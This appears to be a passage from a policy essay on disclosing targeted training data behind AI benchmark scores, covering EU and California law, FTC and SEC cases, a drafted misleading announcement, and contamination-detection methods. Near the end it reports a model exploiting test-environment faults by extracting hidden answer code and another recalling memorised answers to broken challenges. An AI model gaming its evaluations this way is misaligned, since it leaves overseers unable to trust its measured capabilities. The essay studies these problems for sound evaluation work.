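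These business customers can also request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a signatory normally has to answer within 14 days. A company building a spreadsheet product could reasonably ask whether the provider trained the model on tasks like those in a spreadsheet test. The provider might reply that the answer is a trade secret, which the Code also protects, and it is unclear who would win.

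For the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires signatories to give the AI Office a safety report by the time of release. The report includes a high-level description of the training method and data, and how these differ from those of the provider's other models. Risk assessors need this comparison. If a model's hacking scores jumped because the developer had added thousands of practice attacks to its training, those attacks would be an obvious difference to report. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public version has to describe only the risk results and safeguards, and the provider may remove commercial secrets.

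The Code is stricter about training meant to make a model safer. Signatories must describe all their safety measures, including any filtering of training data, and the limitations of each. One of the Code's examples of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make such behaviour harder to detect later. A developer that trained its model on scenarios resembling its own safety tests should therefore explain that problem to the AI Office. The same chapter lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that a test is valid, but doing so does not rule out targeted practice.

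The Commission can now enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post from TIC's en la Web, says that the requests went to more than 30 providers and that some concerned missing training summaries. Providers don't have to state a dataset's purpose in these summaries, so the AI Office can pursue a missing summary much more easily than an undisclosed purpose.

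### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that the law covers systems released since January 2022 and lists 12 kinds of information to disclose. One of these is how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. For a chess program, this would reveal the chess data. A general assistant is intended for almost everything, so its developer can say that the data makes it more useful. The developer must also disclose whether it used synthetic data, but does not have to explain why.

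Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe how industry pressure made the bill vaguer. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and allowed general ranges for the number of data points. OpenAI responded to the law with a short document that lists the same broad kinds of sources as its model cards. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Anthropic's disclosure was the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues thought none of the three was specific enough to change how companies use data.

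xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The lawyer Jason Loring (2026) stresses that the judge did not uphold the law's constitutionality, and found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

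The case then went to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, where supporters of the law filed briefs in July. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from a policy group that supports the law, said a decision was expected later in 2026. If xAI wins its trade-secret argument, states will find it harder to require more specific disclosures, such as the purpose of a set of practice tasks.

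### SB 53 and statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a transparency report with each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, but no developer has to describe its training data there.

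The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and arises from certain causes. These include a model helping with biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The ban might therefore cover a misleading account of a model's hacking skills, but it would not cover a misleading mathematics score.

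Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of practice attacks, then writes in its system card that the skill emerged from general progress and that small groups therefore can't copy it. Its conclusion about risk would rest on a false statement about training. A developer might also mislead by reporting that its model almost never takes dangerous actions in tests, without adding that it trained the model on very similar scenarios. The law could plausibly be read to cover both cases, but no court is known to have applied it to a statement about training data.

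The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from the larger developers. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation, and some of them will know what a model was trained on.

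Federal law could override both California laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, can't either, because it is voluntary. A developer could rely on pre-emption only if an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling displaced the California rule.

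### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data transparency suffer from three fallacies, or gaps. The first, the specification gap, is between a law's goal and the information it requires. They found no legislation on generative AI that aims to make test scores valid. The closest was the AI Act's rule that data for high-risk systems should be as free of errors as possible, which might cover leaked test questions if those count as errors.

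That supports their argument, but their proposal has the same gap. It covers only train-test overlap, which outsiders would check by searching the training data for particular documents. This would miss training on tasks similar to those in the test. For targeted data, a short written answer about its purpose would often be more useful than access to the data, and even full access would not replace an ablation.

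The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what companies do. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agency later stopped random sampling. AB 2013 does not even name an agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money.

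For targeted data, this gap is wide in California and narrower in the EU, where the AI Office can demand documents. Checking is also harder than with food, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice, but nobody can tell from a finished model why its developer chose particular data.

The impact gap is the gap between a disclosure and any change in behaviour. Consumers may not understand what they read, or may find that every competitor does the same thing. Companies may also comply in useless ways. After American law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting was less risky for companies. AI developers could similarly announce that they may have trained any of their models on tasks resembling any public test, which would be true but uninformative. Understanding is less of a problem here, since evaluators and forecasters can use technical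 statements that most consumers can't. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries.

### Misleading claims to customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising of any product. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

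Two other cases involved training data. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

The FTC's case against Workado, announced in April 2025, is more closely related to targeted training data. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate and said its developers had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing, and that independent testing on general text found 53 per cent accuracy. By the FTC's account, narrow training left the tool far less capable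 than advertised.

Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The case shows that the FTC will look at training data when it judges accuracy claims. But both Workado and IntelliVision had allegedly made false statements about their data. Both cases also settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

Competitors can sue too, under the federal Lanham Act. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the juice company POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola under the act over a drink labelled as pomegranate and blueberry, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. Shen and colleagues wrongly describe the suit as successful. An AI company that sued a rival over a test score would also have to show that the claim misled buyers and that it lost business as a result, which would be difficult if most of the industry trained for the same test.

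### Misleading claims to investors

Securities law matters more as AI developers sell shares to the public, because a claim about a model's abilities can then affect the share price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already brought cases over exaggerated AI claims. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning to guide investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its system for taking restaurant orders removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help.

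In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases automatically, when in fact contractors completed them by hand. Like a claim about emergence, all three cases concerned how a company achieved a result, but none involved a test score.

### When leaving something out is unlawful

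In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue a company under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, for saying nothing about a subject (a "pure omission"). They can sue if omitting a fact makes the company's statements misleading. The fact must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the investor must also prove that the company intended to deceive or was at least reckless.

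The FTC makes a similar distinction in advertising, where it judges a claim by the overall impression it gives. EU consumer law goes further, since a trader can mislead consumers by leaving out important information they need for a purchase. The table applies the American rules to the hypothetical model described earlier, which scored 82 on a spreadsheet test with practice tasks and 61 without them.

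| What the developer says | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Nothing about spreadsheets | A pure omission, usually lawful |
| "The model scored 82 on the test" | Unsettled, since the score is true but some readers will assume that it reflects general skill |
| "Its score of 82 shows that it can handle any spreadsheet" | Possibly a half-truth, and in an advertisement also a claim that needs evidence |
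| "We did not train it for tests like this" | False, and unlawful if material and the other conditions are met |

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a misleading statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company is also liable for leaving out material facts that other rules required it to include, although no standard item requires it to disclose the training data behind a test score. The legal protection for cautiously worded predictions does not cover initial public offerings. A claim about a test score could therefore carry more legal risk in a prospectus than in a blog post.

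No court or regulator is known to have decided whether a developer misleads people by publishing a true test score without disclosing that it trained the model for the test. The developer could argue that such training is common and that informed readers expect it. Investors or customers could reply that the developer presented the score as evidence of a broader ability, as Workado did. An ablation would help them considerably, because a developer that knew the score fell to 61 without the practice tasks, and still presented 82 as evidence of general skill, could hardly claim not to know the difference. This gives developers a reason not to run the ablation, but the DoNotPay case shows that an advertiser can also get into legal trouble for not testing its claims.

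## Deciding what to disclose and writing the statement

The law rarely makes developers tell the public about targeted training data, so most of them have to decide for themselves whether to mention it. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. A capability claim invites readers to infer more than the test measured.
2. Targeted training data weakens some of those inferences.
3. Only the developer knows whether it used such data, and how much.
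4. Saying so costs little.
5. Anyone who invites an inference, and knows a fact that weakens it and costs little to state, should state that fact.

If all five premises are true, a developer that publishes a capability claim should disclose the targeted data behind it. The fifth premise is ordinary honesty. We would expect a teacher who recommends a pupil based on an exam result to mention that she had drilled him on past papers.

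Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers responded by letting everyone do it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect, ban or discourage the equivalent in AI, so they recommend giving every model the same fine-tuning, which is seldom possible with a closed model. The analogy also supports disclosure, since anyone using the Mexico City results to predict times at sea level would want to know who had trained at altitude.

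### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for most prominent claims. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying, after the company's Olympiad result, that AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. Five solved Olympiad problems can't establish that by themselves. Readers infer much less from other claims. A rating for a program that only plays chess suggests nothing about its other abilities, and few readers conclude anything from the thirtieth row of a table of scores. Developers can also state that a score applies only to problems like those in the test, although headlines and leaderboards often omit this.

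Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate the second premise by comparing three model families. At the same computing power, Qwen 1.5 had higher raw scores on MMLU and GSM8K than Llama 2 and Pythia, and no Pythia model did better than chance. After equal practice, all three families improved with computing power in much the same way. A reader who inferred from the raw scores that Qwen's developers had a better way of building models in general would have been wrong, at least on these tests. But the premise covers only some inferences, because gains sometimes transfer well, as they did for the trillion-parameter coding model. A developer that has measured good transfer strengthens its claim by disclosing the practice.

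The third premise is slightly too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training data among the things that only developers know, but outsiders occasionally find out. Zhang and colleagues cite the research group Transluce, which found that Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken hacking exercises by recalling memorised answers. They also warn that methods for detecting training data from outside can fail if the developer has tuned the model not to reveal it.

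Developers may not know everything that went into their models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some companies keep poor internal records of what they used at each stage of training, and the developers of both Soofi S and Grok 4.5 included test-related material by accident. With targeted data, however, somebody at the company must have known about it when it was added, even if someone else writes the announcement a year later.

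A disclosure can take very little writing. Google DeepMind described its special preparation for the Olympiad in two sentences, 65 words in all, in Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Cursor used three sentences for its footnote about CursorBench. Such short statements leave a lot out. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, quotes Google's two sentences and remarks that they are pretty much all we know.

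Measuring the effect of the data takes far more work than mentioning it. Zhang and colleagues compare reporting overlap to the statistician's duty to publish a confidence interval, but a statistician can calculate an interval from data already in hand, while finding the score without the targeted data requires another training run. The argument therefore supports a duty to say that the data existed, what kind it was and whether anyone has measured its effect. A duty to measure the effect needs a further reason, such as how prominent the claim is or how dangerous the ability is.

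### Trade secrets

xAI made this objection in its lawsuit against California's AB 2013. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets and the ways it uses them trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

That is plausible for the datasets and the methods of producing them. It is much less plausible for the fact that a developer wrote practice problems in the style of a well-known test, which competitors probably assume already. Julius Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case that Anthropic and OpenAI complied with the same law. However, their summaries were too general to show that a more specific statement would be harmless. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a law article, argues that companies can use trade secrecy claims to shield conduct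 that harms the public, but accepts that disclosure can also do real social harm.

Mitchell told the Senate that transparency can mean anything from showing details to a few trusted people under a non-disclosure agreement to publishing the whole dataset. She advised regulators not to get drawn into arguing about full publication when confidential disclosure would solve the problem.

The objection is still reasonable when the kind of data is itself the discovery. For example, fine-tuning on chess prepared one model for large gains on logic puzzles. A developer that had privately found a similar connection would reveal it by naming the data. It could instead name the ability it was trying to improve and tell only an assessor what the data was.

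### Help for people building dangerous abilities

Naming the data that made a model good at hacking or virology would show others what to collect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering training data can keep models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, including knowledge about biological threats. If removing certain data prevents a capability, a list of that data would also help someone who wants a model with that capability.

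Even a warning that contains no technical detail may encourage a rival. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a mathematical model of this problem. A laboratory has verified that its system is dangerous and can publish a warning, which helps defenders to prepare. The warning does not reveal how advanced the laboratory is, but a rival knows that advanced laboratories find dangers more often. The rival then chooses between its planned schedule and a faster one. Advanced laboratories lose more if it speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Over the range of cases where the rival sometimes speeds up and sometimes does not, the chance that it does so after a warning is

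x = b / [K_H + (1 − q) · u · (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)]

- b is the laboratory's benefit from warning.
- K_H and K_L are the losses that a faster rival causes to an advanced and a less advanced laboratory.
- q is the share of laboratories with a verified danger that are advanced.
- u is the probability that the laboratory is advanced above which speeding up pays the rival, and is lower than q here.

Suppose that q is 0.6, u is 0.4, K_H is 2, K_L is 1 and b is 1.4. The denominator is then 2.8, so half of all warnings make the rival speed up. If the cost of preparing a warning is uniformly distributed between 0 and 5, advanced laboratories publish 8 per cent of the time and the others 18 per cent. If a government then rewards warnings, raising b to 2.1, the publication rates rise to 12 and 27 per cent, and three-quarters of warnings make the rival speed up. There are 50 per cent more warnings but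 2.25 times as much racing. Advanced laboratories still issue 40 per cent of the warnings, so an observer who checked only who was publishing would miss the change.

Ding finds that offering a confidential channel alongside the public one can greatly reduce the racing that each public warning causes, because some advanced laboratories use the confidential channel instead. He also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the laboratory publishes only to prevent that accident.

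These results describe an idealised pair of companies and are not measurements. They may understate the problem for targeted data, since rivals who learn that an ability came from practice tasks also learn that they could probably copy it cheaply. This objection rules out any general duty to publish the data behind hazardous abilities, but not the duty to tell an assessor, because a risk assessment that gets the origin of an ability wrong can also cause harm.

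### Drawing a line

All training has a goal, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask why developers shouldn't use what they know about the tasks a model will face. Their examples range from including instruction data in pretraining to choosing a data mixture by the test scores it produces, and there is no obvious point in that range where ordinary development becomes targeting.

Some cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. A developer has targeted a test if it writes 60,000 problems in that test's format, but not if it adds more good web text. Cases such as Lucie-7B, whose developers chose a mixture while watching a single mathematics score, fall in between. Disclosing unnecessarily in these cases adds only one sentence. The greater danger is that developers attach the same vague sentence to everything, so a useful statement has to name the test or ability and give either the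 amount of data or its effect.

### What users do with the information

People who choose a model by its published score need to know whether the score will hold for their tasks, and the training data is evidence about that. Many users care only what a model does, not why, which is reasonable if they have tried it on their own work.

In a similar experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could delegate each one to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would generalise. Participants who saw only accuracy chose much better than those who saw neither score, but the benefit shrank when most of the pool was poor. In those pools, participants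 who saw both scores avoided the poor systems.

Participants who saw both scores still delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right nine times out of ten, and lost about 20 per cent compared with delegating them all. A data-quality score is also easier to read than a paragraph about training. Erlei and colleagues recommend disclosures that people can act on over complete ones, which is a reason to include the score from an untargeted test in the public statement and leave out the technical history.

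### Whether candour costs more than silence

Google disclosed special mathematical training for its Olympiad result, while OpenAI stressed general-purpose methods. Brown later wrote, in a post about the announcement's timing, that OpenAI's progress had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data". Mowshowitz quoted all of this but still thought OpenAI's achievement was probably more meaningful because it seemed more general. He allowed that Google might simply have failed to share details, but the hints in Google's instructions gave him some reason to prefer OpenAI's result. Both companies had trained on selected mathematics, but Google, which said so in its main announcement, got less credit for generality.

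People do not reliably assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing. Economic theory predicts that they will if they can verify quality and disclosure is free, and that every seller except the worst will therefore disclose. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player could reveal or withhold a fact and another had to guess it. The first players disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many of the second were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

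So the objection still holds, although the mild reaction to Cursor's footnote suggests that the penalty for disclosing can be small. It is mainly an argument for applying one rule to all developers. Leaderboard organisers or a group of large customers could do this by refusing scores that come without a statement. Until then, a candid developer can protect itself by publishing any evidence it has that its gains transfer.

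### Copying and lawsuits over sources

Rivals already copy abilities using much less information than a disclosure statement would give them. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. When the ability is harmless and rivals copy it, the developer loses some of its lead, but customers get more good models to choose from. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the recipe private, which the trade-secret reply already allows for.

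Lawsuits are a more serious worry for a developer that used textbooks or contest problems without permission. The developer can usefully describe the data as "competition problems with worked answers" without naming a publisher, though even that might prompt a publisher to investigate. Listing the sources only in a confidential record reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a court can order a company to produce confidential documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that non-disclosure can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. A developer may have a strong private motive to hide such use, but readers have no reason to accept that motive as a justification.

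### Which claims need a statement

Despite the objections, developers still have a duty to disclose that targeted data existed, with exceptions for hazardous abilities and unusually revealing kinds of data. Mitchell suggested to the Senate that rules might work better if they governed what companies must show instead of what they must do. A disclosure rule like this one leaves developers free to train however they like.

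A developer should publish a statement with a capability claim in any of these situations:

- It wrote, bought, selected or gave extra weight to data in order to raise the ability or score, and it uses the claim in an announcement, an advertisement, a prospectus or a comparison with another model.
- It describes where the ability came from, for example by saying that it emerged or that nobody trained the model for it.
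- It offers a good score on a safety test, or a low score on a test of dangerous skills, as evidence that the model is safe, and it added or removed training data that could have affected the result.

The rule sets no minimum share of the training data, because a small amount of data used late in training can have a large effect. Buying practice tasks from another company also counts, so the developer should ask the seller which tests the tasks imitate.

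Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler rule for when to report train-test overlap. A developer that publishes a result on a public test should report the overlap for that test, using whatever method it prefers. The developer has less excuse for not reporting because it chose which test results to publish. A rule this broad is also practical for targeted data if the entries are short. In a table of forty scores, a developer could mark each one "none known", "mixture chosen by this score", "similar tasks" or "the test's own training questions", and write full sentences only for the scores in the announcement. The entry "none known" lets readers tell a developer with nothing to report from one that has not looked.

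By these rules, OpenAI did not need to publish a statement about chess training data when it released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because users discovered the model's chess skill and the company had not advertised it. It would need to publish one if it later cited that skill as a sign of general reasoning. Developers of an Arabic-centred model do not need to explain their use of Arabic text, because readers expect it.

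### What to record and who should see it

The developer should start the record when it adds the data. By release, the people who built the practice tasks may have left, and the checkpoint needed for a comparison that takes little compute may be gone. The table shows what the record should contain and who should see each item. An assessor here means an independent person or organisation bound by a confidentiality agreement. Mitchell compared the arrangement to financial auditing, in which outsiders examine the books in private.

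| Item in the record | Ordinary ability | Hazardous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability or test that the data was meant to improve | Public | Assessor |
| Stage of training | Public | Assessor |
| Kind of data | Public, in a phrase, unless the kind is itself a discovery | Assessor |
| Amount, including repetitions | Public as a rough figure, exact for the assessor | Assessor |
| Closeness to the test, and how the developer checked for copies | Public | Assessor |
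| Score with and without the data, and what replaced it | Public, or "not measured" | Assessor, and public if the assessor agrees |
| Score on an untargeted test, with and without the data | Public, or "not measured" | Assessor, and public if the assessor agrees |
| Sources, and methods of generating and scoring tasks | Assessor | Assessor |
| Full set of tasks and answers | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to publish | Nobody, though the assessor may inspect samples on the developer's premises |

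Subtracting the score without the data from the score with it gives the size of the data's contribution, as in the spreadsheet test. Publishing both scores may sometimes be safe even when the ability is hazardous. Moonshot published both of its hacking scores without listing the material it had removed. This helped risk assessors and gave attackers little information beyond the fact that the missing material accounted for about ten points.

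A developer with an incomplete record can still write an honest statement, as Cursor did in its footnote.

### A statement for a mathematics score

In this invented case, a model called Heron scores 84 per cent on the 400 problems of the Northgate test, where its predecessor scored 54. The developer had used 60,000 practice problems in the test's format during reinforcement learning. A full statement could read:

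> Heron scores 84 per cent on the Northgate mathematics test. During reinforcement learning, we trained it on about 60,000 problems we generated in the style of this test. We searched them for copied and reworded test questions and found none. A version given the same amount of training on our general tasks instead scores 66 per cent. On 1,000 written-proof questions that we did not train for, Heron scores 51 per cent and the other version 47, a difference within the margin of error. The score of 84 shows skill at problems like those in the test. We have not shown that this training improved Heron's mathematics more widely.

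A reader can work out that the practice added 18 of the 30 points gained since the previous model. The margin of error on those 18 points is about 6 points, so the effect is real. The 4-point difference in proofs has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it may be due to chance. The statement does not reveal how the developer generated the problems or where the examples came from.

The same developer could instead publish this:

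> Heron scores 84 per cent on the Northgate mathematics test, 30 points more than our previous model. Heron is a general-purpose model, and we did not fine-tune it for this test. We searched its training data for copied and reworded test questions and found none. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain and also made Heron better at programming.

Every sentence is true. Heron does many things besides mathematics. The developer uses "fine-tune" only for training on example answers, and it used the practice problems in reinforcement learning. Mitchell described a similarly narrow use of the word "data" by companies that say they are open about their training data but mean only the data used for fine-tuning. The search for test questions rules out copying, but few readers will distinguish copying from practice. The remark about programming suggests a broad improvement, although the 60,000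 mathematics problems may have contributed nothing to it.

Someone who read only the second version would expect Heron to be much better than its predecessor at proofs, engineering calculations and anything else that needs mathematics. Someone who read the first would be far less confident of that. A developer can check a draft for this problem by giving it to a colleague who hasn't seen the record and asking what other tasks the model should now do well. If reading the record then changes the colleague's answer, the draft is misleading, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

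### A statement for a hazardous ability

Now suppose that Heron can also exploit software flaws well enough to worry its developer. The public statement could read:

> Heron can exploit many known software flaws, so we have restricted access to it. We do not say publicly whether we trained a model for such abilities. We use this wording whether we did or not, so it is not evidence that the ability arose without targeted training. We have given an independent assessor our full record of relevant training, including scores with and without that training. The assessor has told us and the government how easily others could reproduce the ability, and has confirmed that our published risk assessment takes this into account.

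The fixed wording matters because if developers said "we did not train for this" whenever they could and otherwise said nothing, rivals would soon learn that silence meant targeted data. For the same reason, a developer that announces that a dangerous skill emerged from general progress, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, gives up the protection of the fixed wording. Unless the assessor objects, it should publish enough to support that claim, including at least the number of practice tasks that rewarded the skill and the score without them.

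The drawback of this arrangement is that forecasters and smaller companies that defend networks would not learn whether the ability came from general progress or from practice. Unlike readers of the mathematics statement, they would have no figures to interpret for themselves. They would have to rely on the assessor, who has seen the figures, to judge that the risk assessment was sound.

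## Verifying what a developer says about its data

A statement like the ones about Heron is useful only if readers have reason to believe it. An outsider without the training data can run several tests on the finished model, but these mostly detect leaked test items. They find few traces of training on similar tasks, so someone usually has to check inside the company.

### Asking the model to complete test items

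The simplest check is to give a model the first part of a test item and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, and the wording is hard to guess, its training data almost certainly contained the item. In 2023 Golchin and Surdeanu proposed a more careful version. They prompted the model twice, once naming the dataset the item came from and once not, and checked whether the name brought the continuation closer to the original. Their best method agreed with human experts in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. But the experts were also judging the model's continuations, so the figure doesn't cover items that a model had seen but did not reproduce.

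Deng and colleagues blanked out one wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. The model supplied the exact missing text for 57 per cent of the MMLU questions they tried. A person can know a subject thoroughly without knowing which wrong answers an examiner chose, although some options are easy to guess, such as the last number in a series.

A developer can unintentionally defeat this kind of test by training a model not to recite long passages, for copyright reasons. The model may then not complete a test item it has memorised. The test also misses reworded or translated items, such as the GPQA questions in the Soofi S data.

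### Looking for unexpectedly confident words

A model assigns a probability to every token of a text. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, whereas in text it has trained on, even the oddest words tend to get a higher probability. Shi and colleagues turned this into a score in 2023:

score = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

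- xᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it.
- E is the set of least likely tokens, for example the lowest fifth.
- |E| is the number of tokens in that set.

A score closer to zero suggests that the model trained on the text. To calculate it, an evaluator needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

Researchers measure such methods by AUC, the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than a text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues reported about 0.72, but their two groups of texts came from different years, so the method could succeed partly by detecting differences in date. In 2024, Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same sources and found that most methods barely beat guessing.

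One of the strongest published attacks trains many comparison models, some with the text in question and some without, to learn how much difference the text makes. Hayes and colleagues scaled it up in 2025 to models of up to a billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Suppose a method reaches 0.7 and the scores of leaked and clean items follow normal curves of equal width. A threshold midway between the two averages would catch about 64 per cent of leaked items and wrongly flag about 36 per cent of clean ones. On a test with 100 leaked items and 900 clean ones, it would flag about 64 leaked items and 320 clean ones, so about five out of six flagged items would be clean.

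An evaluator who only wants to know whether the whole test leaked can average the scores over all its items, which makes a weak signal much stronger. But the average means little without a comparison set of unpublished questions written in the same way at the same time.

Items used in reinforcement learning are harder still to detect, because that stage rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to predict the text of the question. Tao and colleagues found in 2025 that existing methods did little better than guessing on such items. Their method prompts the model to answer, then to criticise its answer and try another route, and checks whether its pattern of certainty is suspiciously similar in both answers. This raised the AUC by up to 30 per cent, which makes detection possible, but such a rise from near 0.5 still leaves many errors.

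### Testing the published order

The questions in a test file are usually in an arbitrary order. A model that has never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than any other, so an evaluator can shuffle the questions many times and compare the probabilities. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 999 shuffles, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,000.

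Oren and colleagues, who developed this test in 2023, put whole test sets into the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their method reliably found the test sets that appeared ten times or more but often missed those that appeared once. Its advantage is that the evaluator can set the false-alarm rate in advance. This guarantee fails if the test set's creators sorted the questions by subject or difficulty, because a model might then assign that order a higher probability even without having trained on the test set. The method also misses a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training, as developers normally do in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

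### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually containing a long random code, that the creators of a test put in its files. Developers can search for it and remove any document that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. People with access to GPT-4's base model found that it could reproduce the code in BIG-Bench's canary string, which nobody could guess. This agrees with GPT-4's technical report, in which OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally entered the training data.

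A canary string protects only the copies of a test that still include it. Someone who pastes ten questions into a forum post will probably leave the string out, and then neither the filter nor the recital test will work. A developer could also remove the string and keep the questions, or train the model not to repeat it, so a model's failure to recite the string proves very little. A model that does recite it doesn't prove that the test leaked, because web pages about canary strings also quote it.

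### Changed items and transcripts

An evaluator can also use altered or newly written questions, as described earlier, without access to the model's probabilities.

Transcripts, the records of what a model did while working on a task, can provide more direct evidence. For example, Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" broken hacking challenges by recalling the answers from memory. These challenges usually require the solver to break into a system and retrieve a secret string, so if a fault makes the string unreachable, a model that submits the right one must have got it from somewhere else. The automatic scoring counted these answers as successes, so nobody would have noticed the problem from the scores alone. The method depends on luck, since a model that recalls the answer to a working challenge can still work through the usual steps before submitting it.

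Transcripts also help to distinguish memory from cheating. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated that the model had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A difference of that size need not come from leaked test items or targeted practice, and METR did not regard any of its estimates as robust.

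### What these tests miss

Like string matching, all of these tests look for leaked items, so they mostly miss practice on similar tasks. Changing the benchmark's format or fine-tuning every model equally can give better evidence of such practice, but neither can establish what the developer did or intended.

Guidance on evaluations has a similar limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports explain how evaluators checked for contamination, which it defines as overperformance because tasks, answers or "close variants" were in the training data or could be found during the evaluation. Close variants clearly include reworded questions but probably not new problems of the same type, so an evaluator could follow the guidance fully without asking whether the model was trained on such problems.

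### METR's assurance checklist

An evaluator who can't inspect the data can ask the developer about it. METR did something like this when it evaluated GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

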